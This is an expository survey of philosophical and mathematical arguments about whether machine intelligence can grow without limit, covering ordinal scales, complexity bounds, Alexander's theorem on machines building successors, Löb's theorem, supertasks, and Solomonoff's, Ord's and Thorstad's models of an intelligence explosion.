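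Ordinary numbers cannot properly measure a series like this. If every step raised the score by at least some fixed amount, the scores would pass every finite number, and no number would be left for the theory above them all. For that theory to have a higher score, the steps must shrink towards zero, although logically each is as much of an advance as the first. Alexander thinks it plausible that intelligence has the same structure. If so, a curve that levels off might reflect only the choice of scale. He suggests measuring intelligence with ordinal numbers, which continue past all the finite ones.

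Gödel's result guarantees that there will always be new problems, but not that any mind will get better at solving them. A short program can print "the axioms so far are consistent" forever without showing any insight.

A more informal argument is that thinking never finishes, because one of its subjects is how to think, and each better method makes it possible to find others. Mathematics also doesn't seem to be running out of interesting questions. On this view, progress might surge and then slow for a long time, but there would never be a point when all that remained was to enjoy the results. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from a finite record, which cannot rule out a maximum.

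### Universal computers and the single scale

The physicist David Deutsch thinks intelligence has a different kind of limit. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in this way, so other minds can be faster or have more memory but cannot have a fundamentally higher kind of thought. He still expects knowledge to grow without bound.

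The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to this use of universality in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, because computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, and no real computer has either. In an endless future, a slow computer would have all the time it needs, but the objection about memory would still hold, because a universal computer with a fixed memory cannot run a program that needs more.

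Kelly also finds no evidence that intelligence can increase without limit. He argues that no other physical quantity is infinite as far as science knows, so he questions why reason should be, and he asks how we know that humans aren't already at the limit. The comparison is weak evidence, since whether anything in nature grows for ever is itself in dispute. Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the top even of the biological scale, though he cannot rule out that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals.

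Kelly's other objection is more serious. Squirrels can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, so it is unclear which of the two has the better memory, let alone the greater intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this point in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list and weight them. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will give a very different figure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs a scale on its vertical axis, and they argue that any such scale would be arbitrary.

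This undermines the Legg-Hutter score as *the* measure of intelligence, along with its maximum, but it does not rule out endless growth. If a later mind can do everything an earlier one could and more, it is at least as capable under any weighting that never gives a skill negative weight. A mind that kept every skill and went on adding new ones could therefore grow forever without anybody choosing a scale. Whether a mind has grown depends on the weights only if it gets better at some tasks and worse at others, such as better at chess and worse at poker. Without a scale, however, "passes every level" has no meaning, so one has to specify an endless list of tasks and say that the mind eventually masters every task on it.

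### What a closed machine can gain by itself

Could a mind keep growing in this way with no help from outside? Suppose that a machine has unlimited blank memory, that nothing enters it once it has started, and that no step depends on chance. As Aaronson, in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, points out, one can then specify its state at step *t* by giving its starting state and the number *t*. The starting state takes a fixed number of bits and *t* takes about log₂ *t*, so

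K(state at step *t*) ≤ K(starting state) + about log₂ *t*

Even after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the second term is only about 333 bits. By then, a machine that started with a million-bit program may have filled a memory the size of a galaxy, but its algorithmic information will have grown by less than 0.1%.

The growth need not stop altogether. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a mailing-list discussion of recursive self-improvement, Peter de Blanc imagines an endless series of different machines, each producing the next. Only finitely many machines have a complexity below any given level, so some machine in the series must produce one more complex than itself. A reply notes that the new machine's complexity can exceed that of its producer only by a small constant. The same counting applies to a closed machine that never returns to an earlier state. Its complexity must eventually exceed any finite level,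 but it can grow no faster than log *t*.

Slow growth in complexity need not mean slow growth in intelligence. A Twitter user named Anton argued that programs cannot improve themselves, because better prediction needs a more complex program and no program can write one more complex than itself. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies that a program can be complex because it is full of mistakes. A comment there compares a program that stores a hundred positions of a ball thrown on the Moon, and fills the gaps with straight lines, with a program that uses the equation of the curve. The second may well be shorter, and it predicts better. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so it does not measure improvements in speed.

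Perfect chess is an even clearer example. The rules of chess and the instruction to work backwards from the final positions fit into a short program, so the complete table of best moves contains very little algorithmic information. A closed machine could start with that program and end up playing perfectly, gaining a huge amount of skill while its complexity hardly changed.

It would gain logical depth, a measure of how much computation went into a result. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) defines an object as having depth *d*, with a significance of *s* bits, if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. To get the chess table quickly, a program would have to contain much of the table already. Under the slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one.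 A closed machine with endless time and memory can therefore produce ever deeper results, each taking longer than the last.

However, some abilities depend on complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers predictors for sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. For every computable predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each guess. That program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of roughly *n* bits, even if its time, memory and data are unlimited.

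A closed machine could not escape this limit by rewriting itself. Its original program already determines how it will change and what it will guess after any series of digits, so under Legg's theorem all its versions count as a single predictor, as complex as the original program. More memory is not enough to escape the limit either, though it was enough to pass every level of Hibbard's finite-state test.

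Gregory Chaitin found a similar limit to what a machine can prove. His example is Omega, the probability that a universal computer will eventually stop if each bit of its program is chosen by a coin toss. Anyone who knew the first *n* binary digits of Omega could find out which programs of up to *n* bits ever stop. They would run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had stopped, until the total reached the number formed by the known digits. Any program of up to *n* bits still running then will run for ever, because stopping would push the total above Omega. Fairly few digits would settle Goldbach's conjecture, since a short program can search for an exception and stop only if it finds one.

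Chaitin proved that a set of axioms with a complexity of *n* bits can establish at most about *n* digits of Omega, give or take a constant. The limit also holds for a machine that keeps adding axioms by Gödel's method, if it adds them according to a rule, because the rule is part of its program and the limit applies to everything the program will ever prove. A closed machine with a million-bit program that never asserts anything false can therefore go on proving new theorems forever, but it will never establish more than about a million digits of Omega.

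The right information from outside can raise these limits. A machine that tosses a coin gains about one bit of complexity per toss and so escapes the log *t* bound, but the tosses reveal nothing about Omega or anything else. The predictor Legg constructs for level *n* has to contain the number of programs of up to *n* bits that produce endless output, and no algorithm can compute that number for every *n*. Facts about nature are easier to get, because a mind can observe and experiment. Kelly argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by thinking about the existing scientific literature, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet.

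How much a mind needs from outside therefore depends on what is supposed to grow. It needs time and a growing memory to obtain ever deeper results, because a closed machine with a fixed memory eventually repeats itself. It also needs an endless supply of new, relevant information if it is to keep learning things that its own program does not imply. If the universe is a closed deterministic machine, the log *t* bound applies to the mind and its surroundings as a whole.

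## Alexander's theorem on machines that build machines

A closed machine could also try to grow by building a better machine, which would build a better one in turn, like the minds in the endless succession. Samuel Alexander, who suggested measuring intelligence with ordinal numbers, has proved that on one such scale the succession runs downhill. His theorem is about truthful machines, which know only true things. If a truthful machine builds another by itself, and knows both the new machine's code and that it is truthful, the builder ranks above its creation. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, concludes that no lineage of this kind can go on forever. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can attempt any reasonable task.)

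### A scale made of programs

The scale consists of programs that print other programs. Each program stands for the smallest ordinal above those of everything it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | the program for 0 | 1 |
| Print "Print 'End'" | the program for 1 | 2 |
| a loop that prints all such programs in turn, forever | the programs for 0, 1, 2, ... | ω (omega) |
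| a program that prints the loop | the program for ω | ω + 1 |

The loop fits on one line, yet it stands for the infinite ordinal ω, the first ordinal above all the finite numbers. A second loop can start from the program for ω and add one more Print each time. Because it prints the programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, it stands for ω·2.

Alexander calls a program a notation if it stands for an ordinal. A trail starts at a program, moves to something it prints, then to something that program prints, and so on. The starting program is a notation if every such trail contains only programs and ends. A program that prints its own text is not a notation, because a trail can return to it forever.

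With more complicated programs, seeing that every trail ends can take serious mathematics. A machine's level is the smallest ordinal above all the notations that it knows to be notations. Here, a machine "knows" a fact if it would eventually list that fact when ordered to spend eternity listing everything it knows. Its level therefore already includes whatever it would work out by thinking longer.

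No machine can recognize every notation. If one could, a program that listed them all would itself be a notation, and its ordinal would be larger than itself. Alexander compares the scale to a ladder on which every machine has some rung it cannot reach, whereas a predictor with a growing memory can climb all of Hibbard's ladder. He argues that climbing requires creativity, because anyone who knows a technique for naming large ordinals can also repeat it, so getting much higher takes a new one. But he admits that a machine could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures.

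### Why the builder ranks higher

Suppose machine X builds machine Y. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that simulates Y, orders it to list forever all the notations it knows, and prints that list. X also knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that P prints only notations. That makes P a notation too, and X knows this. P stands for the smallest ordinal above every ordinal denoted on Y's list, which is Y's level. X therefore knows a notation for Y's level, so X's own level must be higher.

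The theorem applies even if Y is far too fast or complex for X to simulate, because X only has to write P, not run it. Tossing coins during the design doesn't avoid the result either. If X knows that Y will be truthful whichever of several designs the coins pick, X must know that each design is truthful, so they all rank below X.

If a machine printed a copy of itself, the copy would have the same level, so by the theorem the machine could not know that the copy is truthful. W. N. Reinhardt had already shown in 1985 that an idealized machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

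The theorem limits what a builder can know about its creation, not what it can build. A machine that printed every possible program in order of length would eventually print truthful machines far above its own level, but it wouldn't know which ones they were.

### Why the line has to end

A founder at level ω must have a successor at a lower level, and every level below ω is a finite number. Suppose the successor is at level 1,000,000. The next machine can be at 999,999 at most, and the one after that at 999,998, so the founder can have at most 1,000,001 successors, the last at level 0. The first successor could instead be at a trillion or any other finite level, so a lineage can have any finite length. But once the first successor is built, its level limits how many machines can follow.

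A founder at ω·2 can put this off. Its first successor could be at ω + 1,000,000, and a million generations later a machine at level ω would have to choose a finite level for its successor. Higher founders can put it off more often, but not forever, because every collection of ordinals has a smallest member and the levels in an endless descending line would not have one. Fractions can decrease forever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so the argument would fail on a scale that included them.

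The levels in this example are unrealistically low. Any machine that recognizes a notation and understands Print will also recognize the program that prints that notation, so its level cannot be 5 or ω + 1. But the countdown works the same way with ω·5 in place of 5 and ω² (the first ordinal above ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on) in place of ω.

The descendants may seem to improve along the way. They can be faster than their ancestors and better at solving practical problems while knowing less mathematics. Alexander compares them to the hydra in a mathematical game by Kirby and Paris. The hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads, but it always dies in the end if the player keeps cutting.

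### Endless improvement below a master

Alexander imagines the reverse case in an earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*. A master agent spends eternity designing sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, but deliberately keeps all of them less intelligent than itself. For example, the master could be at level ω and the *n*th sub-agent at level *n*.

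The sub-agents improve forever but never reach the master's level. They gain a full level each time, unlike the shrinking steps of 1 − 1/*n*, and they pass every finite level, which on a scale of ordinary numbers would be unbounded growth. Running times of programs behave similarly. For large inputs of size *n*, a program that takes *n*³ steps is much slower than one that takes *n*², and *n*⁴ is slower still, but a program that takes 2ⁿ steps is eventually slower than all of them. Alexander also cites Plato's Protagoras, who promised a student that he would go home a better man every day. If both lived forever and Protagoras stayed the same, the student could improve significantly every day without ever catching up.

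The theorem permits this because it limits how many generations a line can have, but not how many machines one machine can build. The master builds every sub-agent itself, so there could be infinitely many sub-agents, all one generation from the master. But the master has to last forever, whereas no mind has to in a succession where each mind builds the next.

### How far the assumptions reach

Alexander imagines his machines isolated in an empty room, where they only list theorems. He also assumes that they deduce perfectly, so a machine that knows A and knows that A implies B also knows B. He concedes that a real machine might never deduce B, perhaps for lack of memory. A physical machine with a fixed memory can list only finitely many notations before it repeats itself, so a successor with more memory may recognize some that its builder never reaches.

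The trust condition is also demanding, because the builder must know that its creation will never assert a mathematical falsehood. A single false entry in Y's list could mean that P is not a notation, and the proof would fail. Alexander argues that anyone designing a highly intelligent machine would design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. That is reasonable, but a builder could try to make a truthful machine without knowing whether it had succeeded.

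The condition about code is easier for a builder to meet. Even if the builder trained its successor on examples instead of writing it line by line, it would still have the finished program as a file. For the proof, the builder only needs to copy that file, not understand it.

For readers who doubt that the scale measures intelligence, Alexander states a result that does not use the scale. One machine "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. The result is that there is no endless sequence of machines in which each totally endorses the next.

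### Two parents

Alexander found a way around the theorem. Two machines could build a third together, each writing part of the code and hiding it from the other. If they trust each other, both can know that the new machine is truthful, but neither knows its whole code. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the new machine may rank above both of its builders.

This resembles the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which rules out an endless line of organisms in which each is the sole parent of the next. Even plants that normally fertilize themselves occasionally cross with others, for instance after a storm has damaged the part that shields their pollen. Alexander proposes the same law for machines. He suggests that people who want robust machines might create many different ones that can work together on offspring, while people who are more afraid of losing control could create only one, which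 would limit how far it could reproduce.

Using two parents also has a limit. If a single founder built both parents and can work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child still ranks below the founder. This holds even if the parents keep secrets from each other, because the founder knows both parents' secrets. The family might continue forever, with each generation ranking above the last, and still rank below its founder, as the sub-agents rank below the master. Alexander leaves open how intelligent the descendants of the first machines that humans create could become.

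### Löb's theorem and the loss of strength

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) had earlier studied a related problem in agents that act only after proving that an action serves their goal. Such an agent may build a successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the resulting sequence, in which each agent must prove that creating the next one will achieve the goal. Since the successor will act on its own proofs, the builder must show that whatever the successor proves is true.

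If both use the same axioms, they run into Löb's theorem. Write □p for "p is provable". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) states the theorem as

□(□p → p) → □p

If a system can prove "if p is provable in this system, then p is true", it can prove p itself. For example, a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement. Because of this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, a builder can generally prove the reliability only of successors with weaker axioms than its own, so the axioms get weaker from one generation to the next.

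The same applies to a machine that rewrites itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such a machine cannot even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the change. One remedy in the paper is to use the successor only as an assistant that proves theorems, without letting it act.

Löb's theorem alone does not show that the line must end, because a line could grow weaker forever. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) surveys results about endless sequences of mathematical theories in which each theory proves that the next is reliable in some sense. Whether such a sequence exists depends on how strong that sense is.

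| Each theory proves that the next one is | Is there an endless sequence? |
|---|---|
| consistent | yes |
| right whenever it proves that some number passes a test a program can carry out | yes |
| right whenever it proves that some number passes such a test against every other number | none that a program can list |
| right whenever it proves something about all sets of whole numbers | no |

Each theory in these sequences must really have the property in question. The last result, from *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018), is the closest to Alexander's, because calling a program a notation makes a claim about every possible trail of outputs, and such claims are of the last kind in the table. Pakhomov and Walsh also use their result to give each theory a rank. For a large class of theories, this rank equals the ordinal that logicians already used to measure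 a theory's strength, which suggests that a scale like Alexander's measures something real, even if it isn't intelligence.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents for which Löb's theorem does not hold. Their knowledge is true, but they do not always know whether they know something. Alexander's proof does not require a machine to know what it knows, so his theorem still covers these agents if they can know another machine's code and truthfulness.

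### Trust without proof

Proof loses much of its advantage once agents have to deal with the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities, and concludes that these proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not want to modify the second, given the chance. The agents in the paper choose whatever has the highest expected value, and Stuart Armstrong had already observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know how its later self will make decisions, but not what it will do.

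The assumptions are strong. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice, which is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The result shows that an agent that sees no reason to change keeps its properties, but not that it becomes more capable.

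Developers of self-improving AI already let coding agents edit their own code and favour the versions that score best on tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement, so the agent that scores best may not have the best descendants. Permanent changes are even harder to test. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn how good such a change is, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

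A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about this research, prefers to assume that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI below it becomes very powerful. Each generation would then not have to verify a new top level, but it also could not improve the existing one.

### Lineages that learn from the world

A successor can also learn after it is built. Alexander replies that at any moment it has made only finitely many observations, so if the builder were told them, the builder would rank higher again. But this compares the successor with a better-informed builder. In an example from the same paper, an agent learns from a trusted mathematics professor that ε₀, which is far above ω², is an ordinal. A successor that learned this could rank higher than its builder did at the time of construction. It could then build a machine that ranks below itself but above the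 original builder.

The intelligence level of a lineage of learners could therefore fall a little at every birth and rise a lot during every lifetime, and nothing about ordinals prevents this from continuing forever. Alexander's reply does not rule it out. After a thousand generations, someone could tell the founder everything its descendants had observed, which would put the founder above them all. But the founder could never finish hearing everything. After another thousand generations, it would need to hear more, and its level might rise again.

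However, the machines rise on this scale only if what they learn is relevant. Measuring the temperature of a star does not normally show that a program is a notation, so a lineage could learn physics forever without rising. The professor can help, but had to get that knowledge from somewhere too. Suppose the whole world, including its professors, runs like a deterministic program. Another program could then simulate it and list every notation that any machine in the lineage would ever recognize. If the machines are all truthful, this program is itself a notation, and no machine in the lineage can rise above the ordinal it stands for. The lineage could still be endless and pass every finite level, but it would have a ceiling even if no master had designed it.

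## Machines that speed up without limit: infinite thought in a finite time

A lineage of machines that takes a century over each generation will never have completed infinitely many generations. A machine that keeps speeding up might complete infinitely many steps of thought in a finite time, which philosophers call a supertask. It could spend one second on its first step, half a second on the next, a quarter of a second on the third, and so on. After ten steps it would be about two thousandths of a second short of the two-second mark, and it would take all its remaining steps before that mark.

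At any moment before two seconds have passed, the machine has taken a finite number of steps, so its thinking is only potentially infinite. At two seconds, it has completed infinitely many steps, which is an actual infinity. The machine therefore reaches a moment after all its steps, unlike Dretske's George, who counts one number per second forever. Anyone who agrees with Craig that an actual infinity of things cannot exist will have to reject the possibility of such a machine.

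### Thomson's lamp

The philosopher J. F. Thomson, who coined the term "supertask" in 1954, thought supertasks were impossible. He imagined a lamp that is off at first. Someone switches it on after one minute, off after another half minute, on after another quarter, and so on, so all the switching is over after two minutes. It seems that the lamp cannot be on then, because each time someone switched it on, they later switched it off, and that it cannot be off for a similar reason.

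Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that Thomson's description covers only the moments before the two minutes are up, so the lamp could be on or off at two minutes without contradicting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) describes a device by John Earman and John Norton that supplies the missing detail. A metal ball bounces on a metal plate, each bounce lasting half as long as the one before, until it comes to rest on the plate. The lamp ends up on if contact between ball and plate closes its circuit, and off if contact breaks it.

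Benacerraf's reply removes the contradiction, but it also means that a mind's state after a supertask need not resemble its state at any earlier step. A puzzle by John Littlewood and Sheldon Ross, originally about balls in a jar, illustrates this. Suppose that at each step a mind stores ten new memories and deletes its oldest one. After *n* steps it has 9*n* memories, so the number grows past every finite limit. Yet at two seconds it has none, because it deleted memory 1 at step 1, memory 2 at step 2, and so on for every memory. If it had deleted its newest memory each time instead, it would still have had 9*n* memories after *n* steps, but infinitely many at two seconds. Singular growth before a date therefore doesn't guarantee that anything large exists on that date.

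### An accelerating computer

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. Steinhart (2007), in *Infinitely Complex Machines*, describes an accelerating version that performs each operation in half the time of the one before. To fit infinitely many cells on a tape of finite length, he makes each cell half as wide as the previous cell, and the head shrinks as it moves.

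Steinhart also needs a rule for what the tape contains at the end. If its contents settle as the steps go on, the final tape holds whatever they settle to. A machine that writes a 1 and moves on, over and over, ends with a tape full of 1s. If the contents never settle, the final tape is blank. A machine that keeps changing one cell from 0 to 1 and back is Thomson's lamp, and it ends with a blank tape only because he stipulates it.

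Such a machine could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. No ordinary computer can do this for every program. The accelerating machine writes 0 in a cell, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. The cell changes at most once, so it has a definite value when time is up, and that value is the answer. By running all programs side by side, the machine could find every digit of Chaitin's Omega, whereas an ordinary closed machine with a million-bit program can establish only about a million of them.

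Copeland argues in *Accelerating Turing Machines* that these devices are not logically impossible. *Supertasks Accelerating Turing Machines and Uncomputability* objects that the claim that they can solve the halting problem confuses different perspectives on an accelerating process, as Thomson's paradox does. Before the deadline, the machine does nothing that a slow one could not eventually do. Its extra power comes from there being a moment after all the steps when somebody can look at the cell.

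A machine that speeds up without limit also needs unlimited memory, because with a fixed number of states it would only repeat the same loop infinitely many times. But infinite memory is hard to fit into a finite space. If each cell on a one-metre tape were half as wide as the one before, the 34th would already be narrower than an atom.

### Steinhart's hierarchy of minds

In an earlier paper, *Supermachines and Superminds* (2003), Steinhart ranks possible minds by the machines that could run them. He assumes that minds are computational, so a more powerful machine can support a more powerful mind.

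| Machine | Mind it could run | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| finite-state machine | finite | yes: probably every known organism and artifact |
| Turing machine with unlimited memory | potentially infinite | physically possible, at least in some other universe |
| accelerating machine with infinite memory | actually infinite | logically possible, but doubtful as a physical thing |
| still more powerful machines | infinite to a higher degree | perhaps only as mathematical objects |

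Steinhart puts humans in the first row. A cell contains finitely many atoms, and its molecules fit together like locks and keys, which either turn or do not. He concludes that a cell has finitely many possible states, and that a body made of finitely many cells does too. He says he would happily change his mind if the evidence changed.

The minds in the third row, which Steinhart calls superminds, perform supertasks of thought. In one minute, a supermind could read a book with infinitely many pages, each half as thick as the last. It could also settle Goldbach's conjecture by checking every even number. In one of his ways of comparing minds, which needs no numerical scale, a mind is at least as intelligent as another if it can make every inference the other can. By that standard, a supermind that can run every finite mind's reasoning and also complete infinite searches is more intelligent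 than any finite mind.

It would not be the most powerful, though. Steinhart describes an endless series of ever more powerful infinite machines, and says he does not know whether anything lies above the whole series. In *Supertask Computation*, Hamkins (2002) studies Turing machines that keep running after infinitely many steps, using ordinals to number the steps.

Most of Steinhart's claims are conditional. He argues that if such machines exist, and if minds are machines, then superminds exist. He thinks supermachines would need a universe far more complicated than ours, and his examples rely on infinitely divisible space, time and matter. In the later paper he says he is mapping the logical possibilities and will not argue that any of these machines exist, so he describes an actually infinite intelligence without giving any reason to expect one.

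General relativity suggests another kind of supertask, in which nobody has to speed up. The time that passes between two events depends on the route taken between them. In certain universes the theory allows, called Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, Bob can follow a path on which infinite time passes, while Alice takes only a finite time to reach a place where any signal from him can arrive. Bob checks Goldbach's conjecture number by number and signals if he finds an exception. If Alice has received nothing by the time she arrives, she knows the conjecture is true.

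The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes serious problems with the known examples of these spacetimes. In one, Bob needs infinite fuel, and his signals gain so much energy that the slightest noise would drown out the message. Every such spacetime also contains a type of singularity that Roger Penrose conjectured no realistic universe has. Whether our universe permits such a spacetime is an open question.

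### Solomonoff's infinity point

Forecasts of AI progress sometimes contain the same series of shrinking steps. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen when machines could do the work of computer scientists. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

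dc/dt = R*x*

d(ln *x*)/dt = A*c*, with A = (ln 2)/4

According to the second equation, computing power per dollar grows faster when more researchers work on it. It doubles every four years if *c* is 1, every two years if *c* is 2, and every year if *c* is 4. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(*c*² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the *c*², *c* becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity, this takes about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes only about ten years longer. Solomonoff expected computing to be cheap enough for the process to start in about 2025. If the machines were clever enough by then, what he called the "infinity point" would come in about 2036.

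He didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities like this usually mean an equation is breaking down, and he expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold. He thought the most questionable assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, since this had always depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor.

Ord gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose computer speeds take two years to double. If the researchers run on those computers, they work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

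### Why the loop has to shorten

Solomonoff's equations treat progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately sped up the search for the next one. In reality, someone has to design, build or train the improved system first. Ord therefore replaces the continuous equation dA/dt = f(A) with one that moves in steps, where A*ₙ* is capability after *n* trips round the feedback loop:

A*ₙ*₊₁ = A*ₙ* + f(A*ₙ*)

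Suppose f(A) = A² and capability starts at 1. If improvement is continuous, capability follows the curve 1/(1 − *t*) and becomes infinite after one year. If each loop takes a year, capability is 2 after one year, then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next four. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability stays finite at every date because only finitely many loops have finished by then and each adds a finite amount.

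A singularity therefore requires infinitely many loops in a finite time. Ord calls the duration of a loop its generation time and proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold.

- **The Zeno condition.** The generation times add up to a finite total.
- **The boundlessness condition.** Capability would pass every finite level if the loops went on forever.

A system that fails one condition cannot make up for it by doing extremely well on the other. Ord compares two imaginary systems. In the first, the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years. In the second, the *n*th loop takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n* to A. After 13 years and roughly a million loops, A has grown by only about 14 points.

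But the slow improver's generation times add up to about 100.6 years, so it passes every finite level before then. The other system's times, 1/*n*, have no finite total, as the batches of fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on showed. When the slow improver reaches its singularity, the other system has completed about 10⁴³ loops, and its capability is extremely high but finite.

Generation time and doubling time are different but easily confused. If every loop takes a year but multiplies capability by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year. In the simple version of Solomonoff's argument, each doubling is a loop, which is why that argument produces a singularity.

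In continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time is a narrow special case. One example is the equation dA/dt = A log A, which has the solution A(*t*) = A₀^(e^*t*). Starting from 10, capability is about 520 at *t* = 1, about 25 million at *t* = 2 and above 10²⁰ at *t* = 3. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord notes that Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, considered this equation more plausible than one with a mathematical singularity. Such growth is no longer a special case once each loop takes time, because it occurs whenever gains rise faster than capability but the generation time cannot shrink towards zero fast enough to produce a singularity.

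Accelerating progress is therefore weak evidence that a singularity is coming. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would still be finite at every date. Ord shows that here too a finite record cannot establish whether a singularity is coming, since fast growth later can make up for slow growth earlier, or the reverse.

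### How an explosion levels off

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a new way to make chips can take decades, and designing better training for an AI model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but this affects only a small part of the system and would soon stop helping if nothing else changed.

Suppose each loop improves capability by 10 percent, and AI shortens the loop from a year to a week. Growth accelerates from 10 percent a year to about 140-fold a year. If the loop cannot get any shorter, growth stays exponential at that faster rate. In Ord's most plausible scenario for an explosion, growth is exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, and becomes exponential again at machine speed before capability finally levels off.

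The simplest equation for levelling off is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is small, the second term has little effect, so growth is almost exponential. When A reaches half of K, it grows half as fast as an exponential would, and its growth slows toward zero as A approaches K. Capability keeps rising forever but never reaches K.

The ceiling may be lower than the highest possible intelligence, such as that of the perfect player in Hutter's chess world. Ord lists limits that might come earlier, such as the type of chip, the type of algorithm, the available data, or defects in the AI that started the process. A system might also become too large and complex to improve. Two intelligence explosions could therefore stop at very different levels.

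### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against a weaker claim than infinite growth: that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his main objections is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and only enormous increases in labour and capital kept progress going. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves and doesn't depend on who works on them.

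The usual reply, which Thorstad acknowledges, is that many models of explosive growth already include this effect. Ord sets out the standard equation from economics,

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the efficiency of AI, L the amount of research labour and δ the productivity of each researcher. A β above zero makes ideas harder to find, and a λ below 1 stands for duplicated work. In an efficiency explosion, L is the computing power C times A, which gives

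dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

In this model, growth becomes infinite in a finite time if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, for example, the exponent is 1.2 even with both drags. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out an explosion. But this reply depends on the equation, which may not hold over many orders of magnitude and leaves out the time each loop takes.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a process spends a tenth of its time on something that nobody can speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Ord's minimum generation time is such a bottleneck, and a single bottleneck is enough to prevent a singularity.

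Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. But Ord points out that the usual chess rating, Elo, is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. A singularity would show up on both scales, since a number cannot grow without bound unless its logarithm does too.

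The philosopher David Chalmers, a defender of the singularity hypothesis, suggests that a more intelligent designer will build a proportionally more intelligent system. His evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that a single case from the beginning of a field, when the easiest discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about the long run. The criticism is fair, but Ord's result about limited records also applies to the data on drugs and chips, which make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out.

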